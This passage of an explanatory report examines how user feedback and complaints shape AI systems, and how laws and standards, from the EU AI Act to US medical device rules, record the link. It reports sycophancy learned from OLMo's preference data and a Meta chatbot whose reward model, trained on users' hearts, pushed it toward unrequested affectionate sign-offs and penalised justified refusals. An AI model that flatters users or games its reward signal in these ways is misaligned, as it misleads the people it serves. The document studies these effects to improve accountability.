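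The feedback responsible for a model's behaviour can be difficult to find. Blank and colleagues tried to trace sycophancy in OLMo to its preference data. In about 260,000 preference pairs, they found only 11 in which a user corrected a fact, and none in which the preferred answer wrongly gave in. Removing up to 60,000 pairs identified by an attribution method barely reduced the sycophancy. Some pairs contained answers from a large model and a small one, and the large model was much more sycophantic. When the researchers trained OLMo only on these pairs, with the labels reversed, its rate of sycophancy fell to 0.6 per cent. OLMo had apparently learned sycophancy from many slight differences between answers that looked harmless.

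Human ratings can have a similar effect even if each one is reasonable. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that the answers people preferred were on average somewhat more validating than the alternatives, but the differences were often largest where agreement was appropriate. A model trained on such ratings may also agree with users where it isn't appropriate.

Users of Meta's chatbot often sent a heart to end a conversation warmly. The reward model presumably learned that farewells earn hearts, and when its scores were given too much weight in training, the chatbot began to end answers with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", although no user had asked for more goodbyes. The reward model also gave some justified refusals low scores, because few people send a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. In a live trial, the version with the most weight on hearts received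 28 per cent more of them than the version with none, although its helpfulness score had fallen.

The lender should therefore not describe everything its chatbot learns from ratings as something users wanted. Its record should state how staff interpreted the ratings, how much weight they gave them, and which unwanted changes they checked for before the release.

### When someone wants their feedback erased

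An erasure request is different, because one person's demand should change the model even if nobody else agrees. Suppose the gardener asks the lender to erase her conversation with the chatbot and her click. The lender first has to find them in its training data, and it may be unable to without a number such as F-5521. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) notes that many open preference datasets do not identify raters, so their publishers may be unable to find one person's ratings.

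Deleting the click from the dataset doesn't remove what the reward model and the chatbot have already learned from it. Machine unlearning is an attempt to make a trained model behave as if certain data had never been in its training set. The surest method is to retrain the model without that data. To remove the gardener's click this way, the lender would have to retrain the reward model and then the chatbot. If the lender had divided its ratings among 20 small reward models and averaged their scores, it would have to retrain only the reward model that had used her click, but it would still have to retrain the chatbot with the new scores.

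Approximate methods adjust the existing parameters instead, for example by subtracting the estimated influence of the deleted item. If the estimates are as rough as Li and colleagues' estimates for single items, the lender can't be sure it has subtracted the right amount. It also has to consider any other models it has trained on the chatbot's answers, because the OLMo experiments show that one model can pass a tendency to another through answers in which the tendency isn't visible.

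The gardener cannot tell from the chatbot's answers whether the lender removed the click, because one click among a million probably has no noticeable effect on them.

Nautiyal's experiment shows why a planted phrase can mislead, though it would be easier to look for. In one run, the model still answered "QZXBT" to about 65 per cent of the test prompts after retraining without the rewarded answers, because ten examples from an earlier stage of training had also taught it the phrase. An outsider who saw this might wrongly accuse the developer of keeping the deleted data. Even if the phrase had disappeared, that would not have proved deletion, since a developer can block a phrase.

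An auditor with access to the model could compare it with one retrained without the gardener's click. But as Ilyas and Engstrom point out, training on the same data can produce different models, so a mismatch would not prove that the lender had lied. The auditor would have to repeat the lender's training run exactly, with the same code, data order and random choices. Few auditors could afford to do this for a large model.

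Most outsiders therefore have to rely on the lender's records. These should show that the list for preference dataset 13 omits F-5521, that reward model 5 was trained on that dataset, that version 10 of the chatbot was trained with that reward model, and when version 10 replaced version 9. Even if the lender lodges a hash of the list with an outsider before training starts, it could still train the model on the old data, and no one could tell from the records alone. The lender should at least tell the gardener whether it has only deleted her click from the dataset or has also replaced the models trained on that click.

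## How can one tell whether a change answered the complaint?

The lender's log links the gardener's letter to version 8 of the credit model, but it doesn't show whether version 8 solved her problem. Ojewale and colleagues and Mushkani both concede that such records contain the order of events and the reasons people gave, but not causes. In the case of the unsuitable mortgage, the bank would still have to interview staff and analyse its logs to learn why the customer got bad advice.

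If the lender has kept version 7, however, it can give both versions the same applications and compare the results.

### Turning a complaint into a test

A test of change is a repeatable test, based on a complaint, that the developer runs on the system before and after an update. Mushkani requires the test to specify the inputs, the expected behaviour and how to measure the result. The measurement can be a number, a human judgment or a mixture of the two, such as an average of several people's ratings.

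The gardener objected to the lender judging her annual income by her winter earnings. To test whether a change fixed this, the lender can take her application as it stood in February and make a copy in which the same annual income arrives in twelve equal payments. The expected behaviour is that the two applications get similar scores. The test should not require the loan to be approved, because the lender might have another good reason to refuse her, such as large debts.

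Suppose she earns £3,900 a month from April to October and averages £700 a month in winter, with nothing at all in December. Version 7 estimates her monthly income at about £700, and version 8 at about £2,570, the same as for the copy. This looks like success, but the estimate was bound to change because the lender changed the formula for it. Her complaint was about a refusal, so the lender should compare scores. If the pass mark is 600, the results might be:

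| | Her application | Copy with even payments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 7 | 510 | 650 | 140 |
| Version 8 | 590 | 650 | 60 |

Version 8 is better, but it would still refuse her because it lowers her score for the empty December. With this test, the lender could have found the fault in April instead of learning about it from complaints in the autumn. Before running the test, the lender should decide how large a difference it will accept, say 20 points. If its past loans show that people with uneven incomes default more often, it should change the expected behaviour and record the reason.

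A fix can also work for the reported example and nothing else, so someone outside the modelling team should choose similar cases for the test and withhold them from the team. These should include people for whom the same fault has the opposite effect. For example, version 7 overestimates the income of a ski instructor who applies in February, and a proper fix would lower that estimate.

The lender's test on 60 past seasonal borrowers who repaid their loans covers more people. Version 7 refused 31 of them and version 8 refused 14. To see whether this could be luck, the lender should look at the borrowers on whom the versions disagree. Suppose version 8 accepts 19 people whom version 7 refused, and refuses 2 whom version 7 accepted. If neither version were really kinder to such borrowers, each of the 21 disagreements would be equally likely to go either way. The chance of at least 19 favouring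 version 8 would then be

(210 + 21 + 1) / 2²¹ ≈ 0.00011

or about 1 in 9,000. The three numbers in the brackets count the ways in which 19, 20 or all 21 disagreements can favour version 8.

But a model that accepted everybody would do even better on this test, so the lender also needs to check that version 8 still refuses most past seasonal borrowers who defaulted. The lender should also test on people who didn't complain. The old model refused everyone who did, so no new model can give them a worse result, and even one that added random noise to its scores would appear to help.

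Even a good result on all these cases shows only that version 8 is better than version 7. The lender may have trained version 8 on newer loans as well as on twelve months of deposits. To separate the two effects, it can train another version on the newer loans with the old three-month figure. If that version refuses 29 of the 60, the newer loans probably had little to do with the improvement.

The lender should then repeat the test on every later version. Mushkani suggests running such tests before each release, at scheduled audits and after incidents, and recording who measured the results and how they combined the ratings. But a test gradually weakens with reuse, because a team that sees the results each time will tend to keep the versions that happen to pass. Replacing some of the hidden cases every year would help, as long as enough of the old ones remain for comparison.

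### Which of several updates helped?

A developer who makes two updates at once may want to know how much each contributed. Barker and colleagues' demonstration log for an image-recognition model contains enough figures to work this out. The people giving feedback in the log are hypothetical, but the results come from a real model and dataset.

In the log, an outside assessor supplies deliberately difficult pictures of vehicles and requires the model to recognise more than 50 per cent of them. The model recognises 34 per cent. A compliance team objects that this is too low and that the model is overconfident, which could cause serious accidents.

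The developer considers three updates. One is a larger network. Another softens the labels, so that during training the model learns, for example, that a picture is probably a lorry instead of certainly one. The last is data augmentation, which means altering the training pictures to make them more varied. The log gives these results:

| Updates | Share of difficult pictures recognised |
|---|---|
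| None | 34% |
| Larger network | 39% |
| Softened labels | 47% |
| Data augmentation | 48% |
| Larger network and data augmentation | 55% |

The developer adopts the last combination because it passes the 50 per cent mark. If each single figure is the effect of that update alone, the larger network gains 5 points and augmentation gains 14, for a total of 19. Together they gain 21, so the updates seem to reinforce each other slightly.

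How much credit each deserves depends on which one comes first. The network adds 5 points to the original model but 7 to a model that already has augmentation. Averaging over the two orders gives:

network: ½ × [(39 − 34) + (55 − 48)] = 6 points

augmentation: ½ × [(48 − 34) + (55 − 39)] = 15 points

These add up to 21. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value and use it to divide a joint gain among the people who produced it. It is a reasonable way to share the credit, though another rule could divide it differently.

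Developers often work in the other direction with an ablation, removing one part of the finished system at a time to see what gets worse. Here, removing the larger network would lower performance by 7 points and removing augmentation would lower it by 16, which add up to 23. A record should therefore specify whether a figure comes from adding an update or from removing it.

The extra 2 points may be chance. The log has no record of how many pictures there were or whether anyone repeated the training. With 400 pictures, each percentage near 50 would have a standard error of 2.5 points. The developer also chose the updates using the same pictures that gave the final result, which tends to inflate that result slightly. Three of the eight possible combinations are missing, including softened labels with augmentation, the two updates that did best alone.

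More seriously, the log has no measurement of overconfidence, the part of the complaint that mentioned accidents. The developer could have checked whether the model was right as often as its stated confidence implied. For example, a model that assigns 90 per cent confidence to its answer for each of 200 pictures but gets only 120 right (60 per cent) is overconfident by 30 percentage points. The developer dropped the softened labels, which look like the update most directly aimed at this problem. Augmentation may also have reduced overconfidence, but readers can't tell from the log. Half of the compliance team's feedback therefore has no recorded outcome, even though the model passed its test.

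### Searching for the cause of complaints

Sometimes complaints arrive and nobody knows which of many recent changes is responsible. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, has published two accounts of searching for the cause.

The earlier, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, dates from September 2025. Users had begun to report worse answers in early August, but the company found the reports hard to distinguish from normal variation. It opened an investigation in late August, when they had become more frequent and persistent, and found three bugs in the systems that run the models:

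- From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16 per cent in the worst hour of 31 August. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September.
- From 25 August, a faulty server setting occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Anthropic reversed it on 2 September.
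- New code for choosing the next word exposed a fault in a compiler, so the most probable word sometimes disappeared from consideration. The postmortem dates the code to 25 August in one place and 26 August in another. Anthropic withdrew it for one model on 4 September and for another on 12 September.

Anthropic knew that complaints were increasing but "lacked a clear way to connect these to each of our recent changes". Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the day of a routine change to how the company distributed requests among its servers. That change had increased the number of misrouted requests, but staff did not immediately connect it to the complaints. A feedback record that lists only changes to models would not have helped. Dates alone could also have misled staff, because the routing error had begun more than three weeks earlier.

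Anthropic's tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A rare fault is also easy to miss by chance. If 0.8 per cent of requests fail, a test of 100 requests will contain no failures 45 per cent of the time, and it takes about 373 requests to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. These figures assume that the test uses the same servers as customers' requests and that every failure is visible. The company promised to run quality tests continuously on its live systems. Its privacy rules had limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, so the reported ones were especially useful.

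The evidence for the compiler fault differed between models. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5. It withdrew the code from Opus 3 because users' reports were consistent with the fault, and from Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it could not reproduce the fault there. A feedback record should show these differences, for example by marking a cause as confirmed, consistent with the reports or suspected. Anthropic also added a check for unexpected characters to its release process, which is in effect a test of change.

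The later account, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, appeared in April 2026 and mainly concerns Claude Code, a programming assistant. The company traced several weeks of complaints to three changes in the product around the models:

| Date in 2026 | Change | Purpose | Problem | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | Shorten delays that users had complained about | Users found the assistant less intelligent | Reversed on 7 April |
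| 26 March | Old reasoning cleared from sessions idle for over an hour | Make it faster to resume a session | A bug cleared it at every later turn, so the assistant seemed forgetful | Fixed on 10 April |
| 16 April | Instruction to keep answers short | Make a wordy new model briefer | Worse code | Reversed on 20 April |

The March change to medium reasoning effort was a response to some users' complaints that the assistant thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was much faster on most tasks and only slightly less intelligent. The change would have passed a test that measured only delay. After users complained about quality, the company made the effort setting easier to see, but most people stayed on medium. This did not show that they approved, since many people never change a default. When more customers objected, Anthropic restored the higher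 setting.

A test of a change should also measure what the change might damage. For the lender, that is mainly the default rate. For an assistant that has become faster, it is the quality of its work on difficult tasks as well as typical ones.

The bug of 26 March got past code reviews, automated tests and the company's own use of the product. At first, neither internal use nor internal tests reproduced the problems users reported. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments helped hide it from staff. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week. Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use exactly the same version as the public. It also credited users who sent specific examples that engineers could reproduce. This gives the lender another reason to save the application and model version with each complaint, because a test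 on a slightly different system may not reproduce the problem.

The instruction to keep answers short had passed several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, Anthropic used a broader set of tests and removed lines from the assistant's standing instructions to see what each one did. One test showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction. This is modest evidence, because the postmortem doesn't give the number of tests or the margin of error, and when there are many tests, one may show a small drop by chance. But the drop appeared in two models, and removing a sentence takes little effort. Anthropic also found that the instruction did harm in combination with other changes to the prompt, so testing it alone might have understated the harm. The company now plans to run a broad set of tests for every such change and to release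 risky changes gradually.

Some outsiders tried to check Anthropic's explanation. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping Product Changes* describes Stella Laurenzo's analysis of 6,852 session files. She found that the assistant had shifted from researching before it edited code to editing first, which fits the company's account. Another user reported that the instruction to be brief was still there after Anthropic had announced its removal. This user wrote a script to counteract five of the assistant's bad habits and got better results. InfoQ treats this as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but the support is weak because the script changed several things at once and the user who wrote it also judged the results.

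Neither postmortem reports how many complaints arrived before and after the fixes. Such figures would not prove that the fixes worked, but if a complaint continued unchanged after the company removed its supposed cause, that would be a strong sign that the company had found the wrong cause or only one of several.

### Testing again from outside

An outsider without access to a company's records can still test its product before and after a complaint. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) used this method on commercial programs that classify a person's gender from a photograph. The original study, *Gender Shades*, tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the maker of Face++, in May 2017. The companies received the results that December and were named publicly in February 2018.

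All three companies released new versions within seven months of the audit. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini tested these on the same set of photographs, which combined skin type and gender in a more balanced way than most such sets. They also tested two companies that the original study had not covered, Amazon and Kairos. The table shows the gap in error rates, in percentage points, between the groups on which each program did worst and best:

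| Company | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4 |

Raji and Buolamwini found that error rates for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points at the three companies named in the original study, and that overall error rates fell too. Nobody had given the companies the photographs in the meantime, so they could not have trained their programs on the test set unless they had rebuilt it from the published description.

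The improvement is clear, but its cause is less certain. Amazon and Kairos had no earlier results, so the study can't show whether they were improving at the same rate without being named. Kairos had also responded publicly to *Gender Shades*, so the criticism had reached it too. IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates, which is better evidence of a link than the dates alone. A feedback record should include this kind of reason, given at the time of the change.

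IBM's results depended heavily on how they were measured. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women on its own copy of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini found 17 per cent. IBM counted only the answers in which its program was at least 99 per cent confident. Raji and Buolamwini counted every answer but left out photographs in which a program detected no face. A program's error rate could therefore improve if it failed to detect difficult faces. A test of whether a change worked should specify in advance how to treat missing and uncertain answers.

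The companies may also have fixed only what the auditors had tested. For *Saving Face* (2020), Raji, Gebru and colleagues tested companies' programs on several tasks in October 2019, using photographs of 80 celebrities. By then, auditors had publicly tested Microsoft and Amazon on gender classification, and both had released new versions. Their gaps between the best and worst groups on this task were 0.25 and 0.5 percentage points, or one or two photographs out of the 400 in each group. But on age estimation, their gaps were about 29 points, with darker-skinned women faring worst. Clarifai, which no one had publicly audited, had a gap of 19 points on gender classification.

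Raji and colleagues suggest that public audits may encourage companies to correct only the tasks that auditors examine. The results fit this explanation but don't establish it. Estimating age is harder than classifying gender, which leaves more room for differences between groups. Clarifai's gap on age was only 11 points, although nobody had audited it for that either. Each group also contained only 20 people, so a few unusual faces could affect the results. Still, anyone who had used the gender results to predict performance on age would have been badly wrong. If the lender fixes its treatment of seasonal workers' loans, it should run a similar test on its overdrafts and credit cards.

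### Effects that are hard to measure

Some complaints are about things with no obvious unit of measurement, such as accessibility or trust. Barker and colleagues suggest that developers track additional measures for these. For accessibility, people can often agree on what to look for. In Mushkani's waterfront example, raters can judge whether each picture shows a continuous path for wheelchairs. The raters should not know which version of the model produced each picture, because they may expect the new one to be better.

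Trust is harder to measure. The lender could ask applicants whether they trust its decisions, but those who feel most let down may not reply. It could count complaints, but a fall might mean people have given up complaining. Trust can also rise for poor reasons. A friendlier refusal letter might increase applicants' trust while the model went on misjudging their incomes, so the lender should never report a gain in trust without also reporting the result of the test of change.

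The lender may do better to measure something narrower that it can check. For example, it could send half of its refused applicants, chosen at random, a letter explaining how it estimated their income, and then ask all of them which months it had counted. Comparing the share of correct answers in the two groups would show whether the explanation worked. The log should not report the result as evidence that applicants trust the lender.

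Fixing the fault may also leave another complaint unresolved. According to InfoQ, some Claude Code users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's first response, which had implied that nothing was wrong. Restoring the quality of the answers does not resolve a complaint about being disbelieved. Anthropic would have to ask those users whether anything else had resolved it.

Other complaints are about the task itself. Raji and colleagues point out that software that sorts faces into male and female excludes people who are neither, and can do harm even when its answer is correct. A lower error rate will not satisfy someone who objects for that reason. The developer can stop offering the feature, restrict its use, or decline to change it and explain why, but should not record an accuracy figure as the outcome of that complaint.

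## What do laws and standards require?

Rules can require an organisation to collect feedback, to document changes to its system, or to record how the two are connected. The European Union's AI Act and the main voluntary standards for AI cover feedback and changes, but they do not clearly require a record of the connection. US rules on medical devices do, because a manufacturer's record of a complaint must include any corrective action it took.

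### Which parts of the AI Act apply now

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, places its strictest duties on high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including the assessment of people's creditworthiness. Annex I covers AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. A system's provider develops it and puts its own name on it, and a deployer uses it. If the lender offered loans in the EU, it would be both provider and deployer, because it built the credit model it uses.

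Most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Days before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed many of them. Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include the articles on event logs, technical documentation and quality management, will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by Annex I.

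The postponement covers only Chapter III of the AI Act, according to the law firm White & Case's summary, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The articles on monitoring after sale and on complaints to authorities are in Chapter IX, so they formally apply already. Digital Policy Alert's database of digital regulation lists the monitoring duty as in force since 2 August 2026 for AI in regulated products, in its entry *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*.

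The monitoring duty, however, can hardly bind anyone yet. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act does not apply to a high-risk system that reached the market before Chapter III starts to apply, unless its design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, this exempts every high-risk system in use in December 2026 from everything except the Act's outright bans and a 2030 deadline for systems meant for public authorities. The monitoring is also meant to check compliance with requirements that don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

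The exemption gives lenders a reason not to redesign old models in response to complaints. An old model stays outside the high-risk rules if it is left alone, but may come under them if it is redesigned in 2028. It is unclear whether switching from three months of deposits to twelve would count as a significant change.

The table shows what the main provisions require and when they apply to a credit model:

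| Provision | On feedback | On changes | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12, event logs | Nothing | Logs must help to identify situations that may lead to a substantial modification | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 17, quality management | Procedures for communicating with customers and other interested parties | Procedures for managing modifications | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex IV, technical documentation | Nothing | A description of relevant changes over the system's life | 2 December 2027 |
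| Article 72, monitoring after sale | Data on performance, from deployers or other sources | Nothing | 2 August 2026, subject to the exemption |
| Article 85, complaints to authorities | A right to complain about infringements of the Act | Nothing | 2 August 2026 |

### Why event logs don't connect complaints to changes

The European Commission's text of *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to allow "the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. According to Prighter's reprint of the rules for high-risk systems, *Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49)*, these logs should help identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring, and let deployers watch how the system operates.

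For the gardener's application, the log might show that version 7 gave a score of 510 one day in February. From 12 May, it would show scores from version 8. Her letter would not appear, because it went to the complaints department and not through the model. The March decision to use twelve months of deposits would not appear either, because people made it in a meeting. Someone with only the event log would again have to guess from the dates what led to the change. To connect the entries, staff have to record the complaint and the decision themselves, as in the audit trails that Ojewale and colleagues propose.

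The logs are still useful for the first step, tracing a complaint to the refusal and the model version behind it. But if an applicant complains after eight months, the entry may be gone. Providers must keep the logs for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months, according to SpringLex's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs*.

### Feedback and changes in separate files

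Under the European Commission's text of *Article 17*, a provider's quality management system must include written procedures for modifications, testing, monitoring, record-keeping and communication with customers. A provider could use these procedures to link complaints to changes, but it would apparently also comply if it kept a complaints file and a list of modifications with no references between them.

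A financial institution that follows the EU's rules on its internal governance counts as meeting most of Article 17 of the AI Act, including the parts on modifications and customer communication. The exceptions are risk management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents, which remain separate duties under the Act.

Financial rules can be more demanding about complaints. In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority requires firms to look for root causes that complaints have in common, consider whether these affect other products, and correct them where reasonable. Firms must also keep a record of each complaint and what they did to resolve it. These rules apply to loans in general and don't mention models, but they would give the gardener's lender a reason to look beyond her own application.

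The technical documentation is the most promising place to link feedback to changes. The European Commission's text of *Annex IV* requires the provider to explain how each version relates to earlier ones, give the rationale for key design choices, keep signed and dated test reports, and describe relevant changes. The lender could write that it chose twelve months of deposits because of complaint C-0187. But it could also record only that version 8 uses twelve months of deposits, since the item on changes does not require a reason.

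*Article 72* of the EU AI Act requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. Those data could include complaints, but the article does not mention them. A lender might monitor only how many borrowers default, which would leave out applicants who never got a loan.

The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a template, by 2 September 2027. In the Omnibus, the EU removed the Commission's power to make the template binding. Even a voluntary template could help if it had a field for the complaints that led to each change.

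Two other articles come closer to complaint handling. Article 27 requires certain deployers, including those that use AI to evaluate creditworthiness, to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it and to describe their complaint mechanisms in that assessment. Article 20 (reproduced on the website of the law firm Mishcon de Reya) requires a provider that learns its system presents a risk to investigate the causes immediately. The provider must work with the deployer that reported the problem, if there was one, and tell the authorities about any corrective action. Both articles are in the postponed part of Chapter III, and neither requires the organisation to link an affected person's complaint to a change.

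The nearest thing to a requirement to record how feedback leads to changes is in a new ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers systems made for this purpose, and those for which such images are a reasonably foreseeable result, unless the provider has adequate safeguards. These must include measures "to correct observed or reported misuse". A provider that ignores reports therefore risks breaking the law, but it doesn't have to record which report led to which correction, although it would presumably want such a record if a regulator asked.

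### Complaining to an authority

Anyone with grounds to believe that somebody has infringed the AI Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. According to Mishcon de Reya's copy of *Article 85*, authorities must take such complaints into account and handle them under their own procedures. The article does not require the authority to tell the complainant the outcome, or the provider to respond. EU data protection law does require the authority to inform complainants of the progress and outcome of their cases.

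Article 85 would probably not help the gardener much. She thinks the lender misjudged her income, but that would not necessarily infringe the Act. After December 2027, she might argue that the training data represented seasonal workers too poorly to meet the Act's requirements, but she would need to know something about that data.

The Commission's AI Office is the authority for some systems, including many chatbots whose provider also developed the underlying model. Under the Omnibus, it can act on a complaint and order a company to retain documents, but it cannot recover a link between feedback and a system change if nobody recorded that link. If a national authority asks the AI Office to investigate, the office must reply within four months and give reasons if it declines. The Omnibus did not add the same right for members of the public who complain.

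### European standards

Laws such as the AI Act set out general duties, and technical standards fill in the details. If a provider follows a harmonised standard that the EU has cited in its Official Journal, authorities presume that it meets the duties the standard covers. The EU said the late arrival of these standards was one reason for the postponement in July 2026.

European standards bodies have drafted a standard, prEN 18286, for Article 17 of the AI Act. According to *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, by the law firm CMS, the draft turns the article into specific controls that organisations can implement and audit. Providers that follow the standard will gain a presumption of conformity only once the standards bodies adopt it and the EU cites it. The final version could still require providers to link each modification to any complaints that prompted it.

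### The NIST framework

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and consists mainly of outcomes that organisations should aim for. Several concern feedback:

| Outcome | What the organisation should have |
|---|---|
| Govern 5.1 | Policies to collect, consider, prioritise and integrate feedback from outside the team that built or deployed the system |
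| Govern 5.2 | Mechanisms for regularly bringing "adjudicated" feedback into the system's design |
| Measure 3.3 | Ways for users and affected communities to report problems and appeal against outcomes, with the results feeding into evaluation |
| Measure 4.3 | Documentation of measurable improvements or declines, based on consultations and data from use |
| Manage 4.1 | Monitoring after deployment that captures users' input and includes change management |
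| Manage 4.2 | Continual improvement as part of system updates, with regular engagement of interested parties |
| Manage 4.3 | Communication of incidents and errors to affected communities, and documented processes for dealing with them |

Govern 5.2 goes further than the AI Act in one respect, which is that feedback should reach the design. "Adjudicated" implies that somebody has weighed the feedback and made a decision. But the outcome is only that a mechanism exists, so an organisation need not show what happened to any particular complaint. It could produce minutes of its consultations, a list of updates and a chart of error rates without being able to say which comment led to which update.

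*Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* (Kaminski and Malgieri, 2025), a legal study of US and EU rules, found that NIST had weakened the wording of Govern 5.2. An earlier draft referred to feedback from stakeholders, while the final version refers to feedback from "relevant AI actors", a term that can suggest people who work on the system. The change may matter less than it seems, since Measure 4.3 explicitly counts affected communities among the relevant actors.

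In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. The plan did not call for removing the framework's outcomes on feedback.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 adds

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, describes a management system for organisations that develop or use AI. Unlike the NIST framework, it contains requirements, and an outside body can certify that an organisation meets them. It is voluntary unless a customer or contract requires it.

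The standard's annex of controls includes a way for outsiders to report a system's adverse impacts, a process for raising concerns, and event logs. An organisation can leave out a control if it justifies the omission. When an organisation fails to meet a requirement (a "nonconformity"), the main part of the standard requires it to consider the cause, take any action needed, check whether the action worked, and keep evidence of these steps.

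That is close to a feedback record, but it starts from a nonconformity, and a complaint may not reveal one. If the lender had set no requirement about irregular incomes, its model could misjudge the gardener without breaching any requirement. A cautious lender could solve this by adopting a rule that every complaint about a model goes through the same procedure, but an auditor could not tell from a certificate alone whether the lender had such a rule.

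### One complaint about a medical device

Suppose a company sells software in the US that examines chest X-rays and moves those with a suspected collapsed lung to the top of the radiologist's queue. A radiologist calls to say that the software missed collapsed lungs in two intensive care patients. Both had been X-rayed lying down, which makes the condition harder to see.

Since 2 February 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, has applied a new Quality Management System Regulation. It incorporates ISO 13485, the international quality standard for medical devices, and adds some requirements. Under ISO 13485, a complaint can be written, electronic or oral, so a telephone call can count as one.

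The company must first decide whether to investigate. If it doesn't, it has to document the justification, which makes a reasoned refusal a legal requirement. If it investigates, the FDA requires the complaint record to contain at least these items:

- the name of the device, and any identifier
- the date the complaint arrived
- the complainant's name, address and telephone number
- the nature and details of the complaint
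- any correction or corrective action
- any reply to the complainant

The fifth item is the link that the AI Act lacks. This list requires the company to record any reply it sends, but does not require it to reply.

The company must also decide whether to notify the FDA. It usually has 30 days to report an event in which its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or a malfunction that would be likely to do so if it happened again. A delay in treating a collapsed lung could be serious enough to require a report.

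The investigation finds that only 2 per cent of the X-rays in the training data showed patients lying down. The company warns hospitals about the weakness, which is a correction because it deals with the immediate danger. A corrective action removes the cause, which here means retraining the model with more X-rays of patients lying down. ISO 13485 requires the company to verify that the corrective action does not make the device less safe or less effective, and to review whether it worked.

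The company might test both versions on 200 X-rays of collapsed lungs in patients lying down. The old version flags 130 and the new one 168, an increase from 65 to 84 per cent. On 1,000 X-rays of healthy lungs, false alarms rise from 40 to 46, within the limit of 50 the company set beforehand. The company also checks that the new version is no worse for patients who were standing up. After the release, it watches for more complaints of the same kind.

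Retraining could normally require a new submission to the FDA, if the change might significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. This can take months. The company can avoid the delay with a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA authorises in advance. Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve such plans in 2022, and the agency finalised its guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. The guidance recommends that a plan contain:

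1. a description of the planned modifications, such as retraining to improve detection in patients lying down
2. a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each modification, with the results it must achieve
3. an assessment of the benefits and risks of the modifications, and of how the company will control the risks

If the retrained model meets the criteria, the company can release it without another submission. If the model fails, the company should record the failure and not release the model. A plan to improve detection of collapsed lungs would not cover a radiologist's request to detect fluid in the lungs as well. That change would need separate consideration.

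The complaint record and the records of the corrective action connect the radiologist's call to the new version. The plan does not, because the company wrote it before the call and may retrain the model for other reasons. The complaint record must include the corrective action, but the general rules on design changes do not require every change record to cite the complaints that led to it.

The AI Act has some of the same steps, though it has no continuous path from the complaint to the result:

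| Step | US medical device rules | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Recording the complaint | Required, with set fields for those the company investigates | No set record; some deployers must describe their complaint mechanisms |
| Declining to investigate | The company must document why | No equivalent |
| Finding the cause | Part of corrective action | Required if the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights |
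| Taking corrective action | The complaint record must include it | Required if the system breaches the Act, but with no link to a complaint |
| Checking that it worked | Required | General testing duties, but no specific check of a corrective action |
| Planning changes in advance | The FDA can authorise a plan | The provider can document planned changes for the initial assessment |

The comparison is a little unfair to the AI Act, because the EU's Medical Device Regulation already imposes similar duties on device makers, who must manage corrective actions and verify that they are effective. Article 72 of the AI Act lets these makers add the monitoring it requires to their existing systems. The gap matters most for systems that no such law covers, such as software that sorts job applications.

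Adopting all of the device rules would also be excessive for many AI systems. A chatbot with millions of users may receive thousands of complaints a day about its tone, and nobody could investigate each one. But the duty to give a reason for not investigating could apply to clusters of complaints instead of individual ones, which would take much less work.

### Do duties to consult include duties to answer?

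Some laws encourage organisations to consult the people affected by their systems without waiting for complaints. Kaminski and Malgieri found that almost all of these provisions leave consultation largely to the organisation's discretion, with wording such as "where appropriate" or "to the extent possible". They knew of no law that required a company or public agency to adopt the recommendations of the people it consulted. They fear that this will encourage participation-washing, and that people will tire of being consulted once they notice their advice changes nothing.

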